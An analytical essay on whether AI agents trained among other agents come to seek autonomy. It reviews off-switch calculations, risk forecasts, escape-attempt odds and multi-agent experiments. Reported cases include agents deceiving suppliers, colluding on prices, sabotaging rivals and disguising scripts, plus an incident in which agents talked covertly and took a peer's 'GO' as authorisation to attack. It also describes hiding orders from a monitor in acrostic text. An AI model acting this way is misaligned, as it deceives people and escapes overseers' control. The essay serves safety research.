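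A critic gave a counterexample in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and does not press the button. By the paper's timing argument, she has done nothing wrong, because by the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic argued that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall blue and pressing the button was necessary to achieve that.

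Much of the dispute is about how an agent judges the future. Suppose a forager gathers 10 items of food a day, and tonight its designers will retrain it to want stones and gather 10 of those a day instead. If it judges the coming week by what it wants now, resisting is worth 70 and accepting the retraining is worth nothing. If it judges each day by what it will want on that day, both are worth 70, so it has no reason to resist.

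The more relaxed kind of agent is also flawed because, as another participant in the discussion pointed out, it would want to rewrite itself immediately so that its goals were very easy to achieve. The forager, for example, would rather want air than stones, because air is easier to get. The agent's designers could change its goals without a struggle, but it might already have changed them itself.

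Southan answered that the paper addressed only whether instrumental rationality alone would lead agents to protect their goals. He found it plausible that real systems would do so for other reasons, for instance because their developers build them to judge the future by their present values. Training on long projects may well favour such agents, since one that dropped its goal halfway would leave the work unfinished. The timing argument therefore weakens the claim that every rational agent would resist retraining, but it does not show whether the agents people actually train would resist.

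### Agents with little use for autonomy

Some goals give an AI no reason to seek autonomy. Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the delivery. In another of his examples, Sia's only goal is to end her own existence, so she has no reason to protect herself.

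The milk errand limits Sia's use for autonomy but doesn't entirely remove it. If somebody tried to call her back halfway, she would deliver the milk sooner by ignoring them. A short-term goal makes a long effort to gain independence pointless, but it can still give an agent a reason to resist interruption until the task is done.

An agent might instead follow principles. Kokotajlo uses "goals" mainly for the consequences an agent aims at and "principles" for other properties of its actions, such as whether they are honest or whether someone who understood the situation would approve. A forager could want food but refuse to do anything its designers would object to if they knew about it. Jamming the gate would break that rule, however much food it brought in.

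However, training may loosen a principle without removing it. In Kokotajlo's example, developers write "Always be honest", and the AI gets higher scores by interpreting this flexibly enough to permit true but misleading statements. He also describes an AI that follows its written rules when they are explicit and otherwise does whatever training rewarded. Such an agent would obey a direct order to open a gate, but it might let the hinges rust if nobody had told it to maintain the gate.

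*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more generally that the convergence scenarios tend to picture an agent with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals, whereas agents in practice have to make trade-offs. But having several goals doesn't by itself make an agent easier to control. A forager that wants food, shelter and stones can't get any of them while it is switched off, so all three goals give it a reason to want the gate jammed. The mixture helps only if it includes a reason to accept control, such as respect for the designers or a liking for their company.

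### The off-switch with trained values

The off-switch calculation gave being off the same standing as any patch. Training is unlikely to leave it there. Suppose we again draw the value of each ending independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely, and training then adds an amount *b* to the value of being off when the designers ask for it. With *n* patches and *b* between 0 and 1,

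P(staying on is best) = 1 − *b* − (1 − *b*ⁿ⁺¹) / (*n* + 1).

The first term subtracted, *b*, is the probability that the bonus raises the value of being off above 1, which no patch can match. The last term covers the cases where being off is the best option but its value is not above 1. When *b* is zero, the formula gives the earlier answer, *n*/(*n* + 1). Training could also make being off less attractive, as in the first row of the table.

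| What training adds to the value of being off | Staying on is best, 3 patches | Staying on is best, 99 patches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| +0.5 | 27% | 49% |
| +0.9 | 1% | 9% |
| +1 | 0% | 0% |

More patches make staying on more attractive, unless the bonus is large enough to decide the outcome by itself. With a bonus of 0.5, even 99 patches don't raise the chance that the forager prefers to stay on to one half. The same forager at the same gate can be nearly certain to want to stay on or certain to accept being switched off, depending on how training changed a single value.

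Nobody knows *b* for a real system. Ngo's argument implies that competition could make it negative, while designers who reward an agent for stopping are trying to raise it. A bonus that was large in training may also be small compared with the rewards available elsewhere. If the forager moves to a region where every ending, including being off, can be worth up to 10, a bonus of 0.9 lowers the figure for three patches only from 75 to 66 per cent. This is swamping again, and it is the best reason not to be much reassured by the lower rows of the table.

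### Published probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of six premises in the argument that Thorstad criticises. The premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that any earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
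| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The figures are personal judgements, and the total is the probability of a catastrophe, which requires far more than agents that resist control.

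The middle of the table is closer to the question of autonomy. If people can build such agents and have strong reasons to, Carlsmith's original figures imply a probability of 0.40 × 0.65, or 26 per cent, that alignment proves much harder and that some misaligned agents then seek power in high-impact ways. This excludes smaller acts of resistance, such as jamming a gate that someone reopens within hours. It also includes cases where only some agents seek power, so it isn't the probability that a given agent will.

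Kokotajlo's forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. It covers the goals of Agent-3, a fictional AI system that does the work of a research engineer and runs as 200,000 copies inside one company. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated the chance that each kind of goal would feature prominently in an accurate account of Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds can feature at once, so each person's figures add up to more than 100 per cent.

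| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written specification asks for | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intend | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Being rewarded in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward, including convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

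The three forecasters call themselves extremely uncertain, and their figures for an AI that wants reward range from 5 to 50 per cent. The row that includes convergent goals is nearest to Ngo's argument, because it concerns useful things that an AI has come to want for their own sake. Kokotajlo's examples are curiosity, a drive to accumulate resources and something like boredom, but not autonomy. The same row covers everything else that might have gone along with reward, such as making the score in a video game go up, and Kokotajlo thinks convergent goals are less likely because they are only a narrow part of this range. A figure of 50 or 80 per cent for the whole row is therefore weak evidence that an AI would want freedom.

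The forecast also leaves out autonomy as a means to other goals. An AI that had learned an unintended version of its instructions might resist correction to follow that version, even if it didn't value freedom in itself.

Neither estimate is about multi-agent training. Carlsmith's premises don't specify how developers train the agents. Kokotajlo's Agent-3 learns from video games, mathematics and coding problems, computer tasks and records of earlier versions at work. Its copies share memories while they work, but Kokotajlo doesn't describe training it to compete or cooperate with other agents. Estimating the effect of other agents would require one probability for systems trained among them and another for similar systems trained alone, but Carlsmith and Kokotajlo each give only one set of figures.

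### When a small chance is enough

Sceptics have shown that the push towards autonomy may be weak, but a weak push can still matter. Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. A much smaller chance could matter for ordinary agents, because companies run so many of them.

Suppose an agent takes an opportunity to escape control 1 time in 10,000. A company with 1,000 agents, each with 100 such opportunities, should expect 10 attempts. If the opportunities are independent, the probability of at least one attempt is above 99.9 per cent.

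Escape attempts by copies of one model probably aren't independent, because the copies share whatever values training gave the model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that training left the model with a wish for autonomy, and that only a model with this wish tries to escape, 1 time in 10,000. Over 100,000 opportunities, the company then has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no attempts and a 10 per cent chance of having a model that makes about 10. Running more copies doesn't change the odds that the model has the wish, but it makes an escape attempt more likely if the model does.

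A wish that so rarely leads to action would also be hard to detect before release. If developers gave such a model 300 opportunities to escape in a test, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that it took none.

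## How the design of multi-agent training changes what agents learn to want

Developers may fail to find a rare wish for autonomy in a finished model, but they could try to prevent training from producing one. Whether they succeed depends on how much they can influence what agents learn. On one view, training among other agents has no fixed tendency towards autonomy, and the result depends on how the training is designed, including who shares a reward with whom, who gives instructions, what agents can do to one another and whether anything is scarce. Two laboratories that both train agents in groups could therefore produce agents that resist instructions in one case and wait for them in the other.

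To test this view, researchers would have to compare agents trained under different rules and check whether the rules had changed the agents' goals or only taught them new strategies. For example, a forager that blocks its neighbour only to get more food should stop once the neighbour no longer eats the same food, but few experiments check for this.

### Selecting for obedience

Ngo accepts much of this view. He thinks competition can entrench bad motives, but also that designers could select for obedience by changing the structure of the training world. He draws on the evolution of altruism. In a mathematical account by Fletcher and Doebeli, altruism can develop when cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance. People do this by recognising relatives, watching how others behave and passing on what they have seen. Ngo infers that different conditions would have made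 our ancestors more altruistic. For instance, if they could have looked into one another's brains, cooperation would have been easier and more rewarding. He offers such cases to build intuition and doesn't think they are robust enough to serve as plans for safe AI.

A more direct way to get cooperative agents is to make each agent's reward depend on the other agents' rewards. Ngo expects this to work much better than imitating evolution. But an agent that wants to help its partners could still come to value resources, because they are useful for helping. He would like agents that care only about fulfilling other agents' goals.

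The design that most interests him separates planning from work. A planner receives detailed written instructions for a task that it can't complete alone. A worker earns the same reward but never sees the instructions, and the planner can send it only short commands and feedback. The worker therefore has to work out the task from those messages. Designers train the pair on a very wide range of tasks, so that the worker learns to infer what a planner wants in general. They also pair each worker with many planners, so that it doesn't learn to obey just one.

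The instructions change partway through an episode, and the reward changes with them. Suppose a planner sends a forager out for food or stones, equally often, in an episode with two halves. The forager can gather 10 items in each half, and only items of the kind the planner wants at the time count toward the score. The table gives average scores for three possible foragers.

| Worker | Order never changes | Order changes at half-time in half of all episodes |
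|---|---|---|
| Follows the latest order | 20 | 20 |
| Follows the first order and ignores later ones | 20 | 15 |
| Gathers food whatever the order | 10 | 10 |

If a worker's instructions never change during a task, training rewards it equally whether it keeps listening or stops once it has started. The designers would discover the difference only later, when they tried to redirect an agent in the middle of a job. Changing the instructions mid-task during training penalizes workers that stop listening.

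Ngo hopes that, for any unwanted goal the worker might learn, some task in the range will make pursuing that goal a worse strategy than following the planner. The designers then wouldn't have to identify the unwanted goal. But the range has to include orders to stop as well as orders to change jobs.

The worker could also learn to want the reward and treat orders only as clues to how to earn it. This makes no difference while the planner knows more than the worker. But suppose the planner names the right item 90 per cent of the time and the worker, after looking around the field, could name it 95 per cent of the time. A worker that overrules the planner would score higher, so training would favour overruling.

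Ngo suggests three further changes that would reward obedience. The first is specialisation, which deals with the knowledgeable worker. If a worker sees little of the field and the planner sees most of it, the worker usually earns more reward by following orders than by overruling them. Second, designers could build a world in which agents have to learn most of what they need to know from others, which rewards them for listening, and could add a permanent record that every agent can read and write. Third, they could set tasks that need many agents at once. An agent that goes its own way achieves little in such tasks, and the others may learn to detect and punish disobedience because it leaves them worse off.

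All these changes work by keeping an agent dependent on others. A company that wants an agent to work alone for weeks will be reluctant to limit the information the agent has, so the most useful agents may be the hardest to train this way.

Ngo's chief concern about the proposal is that agents could learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents but not humans, who are very different. He would have people take part directly in some of the training, but expects their time to be too expensive for more than a small minority of it. A reader of the proposal also pointed out that nothing in the set-up keeps the planner and worker using English, because any private code would serve them as well. Even with a penalty for messages that don't look like English, a planner could hide its real orders in the first letter of each word.

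As a default safety test, Ngo would put an agent into unfamiliar simulated worlds with AI systems it had never met and see whether they cooperated, especially by obeying one another. Passing would show that the agent's obedience extends to unfamiliar AI systems, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent would obey a person.

### Scarcity, shared prey and locked boxes

The earliest experiments relevant to the general view predate the proposal and had other purposes. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents in two simple games. In one, Gathering, both agents collected apples, which grew back after a while. Each agent could fire a beam at the other, and enough hits briefly removed the target from the game. Firing earned no reward in itself. Agents trained where apples were plentiful mostly left each other alone, while those trained where apples were scarce fired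 much more often.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two hunters chased a single prey. A capture earned a larger reward if both hunters were close by, and the larger this bonus was, the more the agents hunted together. The researchers also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation was that aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Whether greater ability made agents more hostile or more helpful therefore depended on the rules of the game.

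The agents had learned a strategy for getting apples, the only thing they were rewarded for. Removing a rival left more apples for the agent that fired. The experiment compared agents trained under different conditions, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained where apples were scarce would keep firing where they were plentiful. It also didn't measure anything like autonomy. The beam is a form of interference, but no agent had a supervisor whose control it could accept or resist.

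OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment came closer to the rich worlds that Ngo had in mind. Teams of simulated agents played in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored the reverse. The seekers had to wait at the start of each round while the hiders prepared. Agents could move objects or lock them in place, and the other team couldn't unlock them. The agents got no reward for touching the objects.

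At first the seekers chased the hiders. After millions of rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in using ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. The seekers then found that they could climb onto a box and ride it across the arena to a shelter, which the designers hadn't foreseen. In the end the hiders locked every movable object before the seekers could start.

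The hiders locked the boxes because loose boxes led to capture, so this too is a learned strategy, even though taking control of everything opponents might use looks a lot like jamming a gate. OpenAI also moved trained agents to new tasks, such as remembering where objects were and building to a plan. The agents did modestly better than two comparison groups on three of the five tasks. These tasks tested whether skills carry over. To test for a goal, the researchers could have put hiders in an arena without seekers, given them something better to do, and counted how often they still stopped to lock the boxes. The experiment also had no overseer, so it didn't measure autonomy in the sense meant here.

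In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues measured how much power an agent gained in games where no other agent was learning. Their benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of 134 human-written text adventures with more than half a million scenes. A language model labelled the scenes, recording, for example, whether a choice brought the player's character money or influence over others, and whether it harmed anyone. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its game score gained more power and did more harm than an agent that chose at random.

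The researchers told language models to behave ethically, and penalized the trained agent for choices that another model judged harmful. Both methods reduced harm, but usually also lowered the number of points scored.

The result is again about strategy, because an agent that learns which choices earn points will learn to be ruthless in stories that reward ruthlessness. The labels also describe only a character's standing within a story, and don't cover whether the agent would let its designers stop or retrain it. The main lesson for the argument about other agents is that rewarding ambition was enough to produce power-seeking play, even though the other characters followed a script and there was no autocurriculum.

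### Competing for an audience

Language models start with far more knowledge of people than these game-players did, including how to mislead them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media, and found that the models behaved worse as they became more successful.

| Setting | Gain in success | Change in behaviour |
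|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The percentages are relative increases, so they don't measure how common the behaviour became. Disinformation would rise by 188.6 per cent if it went from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 10 in 100 to about 29. In relative terms, misbehaviour grew faster than success in every setting, and about 25 times as fast in social media.

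The training rewarded whatever persuaded the audience, and false claims can be persuasive. El and Zou report that the misbehaviour emerged even when they explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful. The trained models were therefore not fully following their instructions, which is a mild failure of control. It falls short of autonomy-seeking, because ignoring a rule about honesty doesn't reduce anyone's ability to correct the model afterwards.

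The headline results don't show whether the models had come to value deception or approval, or had only learned how to win over audiences. A model that had learned only how to win over audiences should go back to telling the truth when it writes for someone who gains nothing from flattery and has no vote or money to give, while one that valued deception would keep deceiving. The results also don't separate the effect of rivalry from that of an easily fooled audience, since a single seller rewarded for its sales might learn the same tricks.

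### Rival vending businesses

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market, AI models run rival vending machines at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to a description quoted by Futurism. The models don't learn from this test, but it can still show the effects of a change in their earlier training. Anderson writes that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the test, and that these behaviours disappeared in Opus 4.8, after Anthropic removed the training it blamed for them.

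Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors had. The company found no instance of the deceptive and power-seeking behaviour it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 also did worse in the Arena.

In June 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5, and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return of tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. The model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had reached a record average balance of $11,182 over a simulated year while inventing supplier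 bids.

This history fits Anthropic's diagnosis but does not confirm it. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may differ in many ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of one kind of training. The later return of the behaviour could mean that Anthropic restored some of the old training, or that other training also leads to it. Deceit is also not simply a requirement for doing well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to its suppliers and refunding its customers, although it did take part in price cartels.

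The test's instructions told each model to make as much money as possible. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it because that would be profitable, so the plan served a goal that somebody else had supplied. Because the plan was also a way to gain power over a rival, the Arena is more relevant to autonomy than the arena with the boxes. But nobody tried to close the business or take control of its money, so the results don't show whether the models that dominated their rivals would also have resisted their owners.

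### Training agents to work for other agents

Subagent training is the closest current practice to Ngo's planner and worker. As far as the public record shows, it lacks some of his safeguards, notably instructions that change within an episode. It has still provided some evidence about his worry over whom such agents will obey.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's inquiry found rare cases in its training records of agents working together without any collaboration tool. OpenAI believes this began as generalisation from multi-agent training, which rewards collaboration.

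According to OpenAI, such an exchange would start when an agent left a note on shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid for itself. Another agent found the note and sometimes inferred that other agents were present and that it could use the same place to communicate with them. In an example OpenAI invented to match what it saw, an agent puts its answer to question 12 in a web address, along with a request for the answer to question 19. Training then reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

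Anderson writes that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in causing agents to defer to one another. In its own summary of the incident, however, OpenAI links multi-agent training to the unauthorised communication. It treats the agents' habit of adopting one another's goals as a separate problem and does not attribute it to training. The habit is well documented. For example, one agent paused because it thought an attack on outside systems was unauthorised, then went ahead after taking another agent's message, "GO", as authorisation.

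Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed even the narrower claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the main independent inquiry with help from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), lists how the behaviour arose during training among the questions outside its scope. OpenAI could test its explanation by training one copy of a model with the collaboration tool and another without it, then counting how often each looks for other agents where it should be working alone.

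METR found that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results would help the other agents. This behavior needs explaining because reinforcement learning normally strengthens whatever raises an agent's own score.

A forum post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, proposes that OpenAI had trained agents on a shared reward. OpenAI had done this before with OpenAI Five, its team of Dota 2 agents. A setting called "team spirit", between 0 and 1, determined how much each agent's reward depended on the team's average result rather than its own.

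Suppose five agents each have a 30 per cent chance of solving a task of their own. One of them could run an experiment that is certain to make it fail but raises the chances of the other four to 50 per cent. Its own expected score would fall from 0.3 to 0, while the team's average would rise from 0.3 to (4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.4. If τ is the team-spirit setting, the agent's expected reward is 0.3 without the experiment and

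(1 − τ) × 0 + τ × 0.4 = 0.4τ

with it. Training therefore favours the sacrifice when τ is above 0.75 and discourages it when τ is lower. One number, chosen by the designers, determines whether agents learn to put the group first.

One reader of the post doubted that companies train language models this way, since they usually reward each model for its own answer. Another thought ordinary subagent training might be enough. If a subagent's reward depends on how well the orchestrator does, the subagent may learn just to follow instructions it finds in its surroundings, much as ants follow trails left by other ants without concern for the colony. The reader added that this wouldn't apply to Moonshot's method, which doesn't train subagents on the orchestrator's result.

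If agents learned from a shared reward, they should make sacrifices when they expect the group to benefit, whereas if they learned to follow whatever instructions they find, they should make sacrifices when asked. METR found cases of both. Some agents volunteered, and one that could still have passed its own test weighed the benefit to the group against its own risk and called off its experiment. Others gave in to "recruiters", agents whose job was to talk peers that were nearly out of working time into taking part.

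Either explanation would involve a change in what agents pursue, not just in how they score points. An agent that gives up its score in a test where no reward is shared is acting on something it learned in training, as the key-collecting agent did when it had run out of boxes. This result is therefore the field's best candidate for a new goal, though a habit of obeying nearby messages would look much the same, and what training produced the behavior is still conjecture.

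When an agent drops its task because a peer asked it to, the people in charge lose control of it, though it would be strange to say the agent wants autonomy. It now takes direction from agents they never put in charge. This is close to the failure Ngo foresaw, in which obedience learned among artificial agents doesn't extend to humans. An agent devoted to its group might accept its own shutdown and resist only a shutdown of the whole group.

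OpenAI says it is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Claude's training against adversarial agents had a similar aim, but Anderson warns that agents under pressure to withstand exploitation by others may become more tied to their current goal and so harder to correct. A laboratory could test for this by interrupting an agent halfway through a task with the same order to stop, sent in some runs by its owner, in others by its assigned orchestrator and in others by an unknown agent. The training works as intended if it lowers compliance only with the unknown agent. If it also lowers compliance with the owner, it has made the agent more autonomous than its designers wanted.

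## Whether the presence of other agents makes autonomy more or less useful

Other agents affect how useful autonomy is to an agent, so they can change what it does without changing what it wants. Omohundro's chess robot has only its owners to deal with. A forager in a crowded field also has neighbours that can rob it, trade with it, report it to the designers or help it jam the gate. Jamming the gate becomes a better or worse plan depending on which of these the neighbours are likely to do.

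### Two agents in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) extends Turner and colleagues' POWER, the average value of an agent's options over many possible goals, to a world with two agents. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human learns first, in an environment that doesn't adapt to it, and learns a separate policy for each of many reward functions. Harris and Suo then freeze those policies and train the AI against them, again with many reward functions. They chose this order because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that people will seem not to change.

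The AI's POWER in a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ | π) − *R*(*s*)]

where π is the human's frozen policy, *V* is the most the AI can earn against it, *R* is the AI's reward, and E averages over pairs of reward functions, one for each agent. The human's POWER has the same form. But the human keeps following what it learned before the AI arrived, which may no longer be its best policy.

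With these definitions, the researchers could measure how far the agents share terminal goals separately from how far they share instrumental ones. The correlation between the agents' rewards measures the first, and the correlation between their POWERs across all states measures the second. The POWER correlation is negative if situations that give one agent good prospects tend to give the other bad ones.

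The agents moved around a maze with 31 open squares. The researchers drew each agent's rewards independently, so the agents' terminal goals had a correlation of zero. The correlation between their POWERs was still negative in every version.

| How far ahead the agents look | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| A short way (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| A long way (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

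Blocking brought the short-sighted agents' interests slightly closer together, because both had more options when they stood apart. It pushed the far-sighted agents' interests further apart, and the AI then had the most POWER where it was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage reportedly appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9, but those runs weren't published.

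Sharing some goals reduced the conflict between the agents. In earlier experiments on a grid of nine squares, the same researchers gave the two agents identical rewards in some draws and independent rewards in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWERs rose from about −0.5 to zero when the rewards were identical in roughly a fifth of the draws.

When the agents could share a square, the human had less POWER if the AI stood at a junction with several exits, but the AI's POWER barely depended on where the human stood. The human therefore had a reason to confine the AI, and the AI, which had more POWER at junctions, had a reason to avoid confinement. A neighbour with unrelated goals can thus make autonomy more useful because the neighbour would gain from restricting the agent.

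However, the conflict depends on the agents' goals. Each reward function in the maze gave a value to every pair of positions, so the human usually cared where the AI was. If each agent had cared only about its own position and could pass through the other, neither would have affected the other's prospects, and the correlation would have been zero. A forager that wants fruit and a neighbour that wants stones may not conflict until they need the same path. The maze also had no overseer who could switch the AI off, and its human never adapted to the AI, which probably exaggerates the AI's advantage.

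### Three agents and one program

Anthropic created a sharper conflict between agents of equal standing. It told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies worked from separate virtual machines (simulated computers) on a program that ran on a fourth, and none knew about the others at first. The company watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

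Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Claude Opus 4.8 planned to give its script a harmless-looking name so that rivals' searches would miss it.

The models differed most in how they ended the conflict. Agents based on Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. But the more capable models weren't always peaceful. In some runs, agents based on Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, locked out their rivals before negotiating.

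Each agent had reason to lock the others out even if it didn't value freedom for its own sake, because it couldn't finish its user's task while they kept undoing its work. An agent working on the program alone would have had nobody to lock out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rivals make it useful to prevent interference, at least when the agents' goals are incompatible.

The experiment gives less evidence about freedom from human control. In many of the truces, the agents asked a person to step in, which is the opposite of escaping supervision. But a process that an agent has hidden from its rivals may also be harder for an administrator to find. The experimenters could have learned more by ordering one agent to stop mid-fight and comparing its response with that of an agent working alone.

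The truces could also reduce human control. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program run fastest. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the losers handed over the program and abandoned their own instructions. The agents resolved the conflict peacefully, but they made a decision that belonged to the people who gave them the work.

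### When trade pays better than seizure

When rivals can fight back, cooperation may be the best plan from the start. Some writers, including Waser (2008), have argued that trade and cooperation are convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems will have to become ethical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tested this idea with a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

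The paper models an agent in a world of separate regions. The agent uses resources to change each region, can sometimes extract more resources than it uses, and judges outcomes by adding up the value it places on every region's final state. Suppose it doesn't care what happens in one region, but could extract enough there to achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could. The paper proves that every optimal plan then takes something from that region. An agent that cares a little about the region will do the same if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by changing the region.

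In this model, an agent trades only as long as trade brings it more than force would. Suppose a neighbour's patch yields 10 items of food a day, and the forager can gain 3 a day by trading stones for fruit. It could instead seize the patch and take all 10, but it would then have to guard it. If the neighbour is strong, guarding uses up the equivalent of 8 items a day, which leaves 2, so trade is better. If the neighbour is weak, guarding uses up only 1, which leaves 9, so seizure is better.

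Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore accept Waser's argument only for machines that aren't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. When agents are roughly equal in power, the others can make it disadvantageous for one to break away, but this protection weakens as one agent or alliance becomes more powerful than the rest.

The model has trouble with settings that include other agents, as its creators acknowledge. It treats those agents as part of the environment and assumes that the agent being modelled can predict how they will respond. In reality, other agents may change their behaviour because they have worked out what that agent wants.

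Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that such situations produce exceptions to the usual list of convergent goals. Their example, much like Bostrom's promise-keeping forager, is an agent that changes its goals to always honour contracts so that others will deal with it.

The same reasoning could make human control valuable to an agent. If the designers punish cheating by closing a forager's patch, its neighbours can trust it to repay a loan of food, because it would lose the patch if it cheated. If it jammed the gate, it would lose their trust as well as the designers' goodwill. But being hard to stop can also be an advantage in bargaining. A neighbour that can have the forager paused by complaining to the designers can demand food in return for keeping quiet. If the forager jammed the gate, the neighbour could not carry out that threat.

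A confusing opponent can also give an agent reason to consult a person. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studied an agent that defends against an attacker without knowing which of two games they are playing. Typically, the less certain the defender was about the game, the more likely it was to do best by asking its human overseer. This depended on the overseer's judgement, and a defender whose overseer always chose the worse move never had a reason to ask.

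### Reputation and mutual policing

A reputation restrains an agent only if others can recognise the agent, remember what it did and withhold something it wants. Anthropic observes that today's agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them. People can also copy an agent or give it another job. An agent whose neighbours are replaced every day can cheat each new group in turn. Companies could change this by giving agents lasting identities and records that other agents can check, but those records would also have to cover an agent's copies.

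Peers could also prevent an agent from breaking away by watching it and reporting what they see, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing well about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

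A witness must also persuade the others. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose an option when the facts they all knew favoured the wrong one and facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups based on the other models. No agent in these tests was trying to escape control, so the tests measure skills that agents would need to police one another but don't show whether they would do so.

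Agents that can police one another may not do so when the harm falls on someone else. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and gave them a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Each seller had a reason to punish a rival that undercut it but no reason to protect the customers. Foragers might likewise stop a neighbour from stealing their food but ignore one that jams the designers' gate, especially if the open gate was a nuisance to them all.

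The agents best placed to report misconduct may also be involved in it. Anderson, writing about the attack on Hugging Face, says there is currently no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents tried to report or stop the group. He suggests that agents were unlikely to find the group's message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### How peers change the value of breaking away

Suppose the forager gets 10 items of food if it complies with its designers. If it tries to break away, it gets 15 items with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Trying to break away then yields 15*p* items on average, which is more than 10 when *p* is above 2/3.

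If the forager has a 0.8 chance of succeeding alone, breaking away is worth 12, so it breaks away. If watchful peers cut that chance to 0.5, the value falls to 7.5 and the forager complies. If willing allies raise the chance to 0.9, the value rises to 13.5.

Peers can also change the other numbers. If neighbours refuse to trade with a forager that has broken away, success might be worth only 11. If a rival takes 4 items whenever the designers pause the forager, complying is worth only 6.

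| Situation | Value of complying | Value of breaking away | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers involved | 10 | 0.8 × 15 = 12 | Break away |
| Watchful peers | 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | Comply |
| Willing allies | 10 | 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 | Break away |
| Neighbours refuse to trade afterwards | 10 | 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 | Comply |
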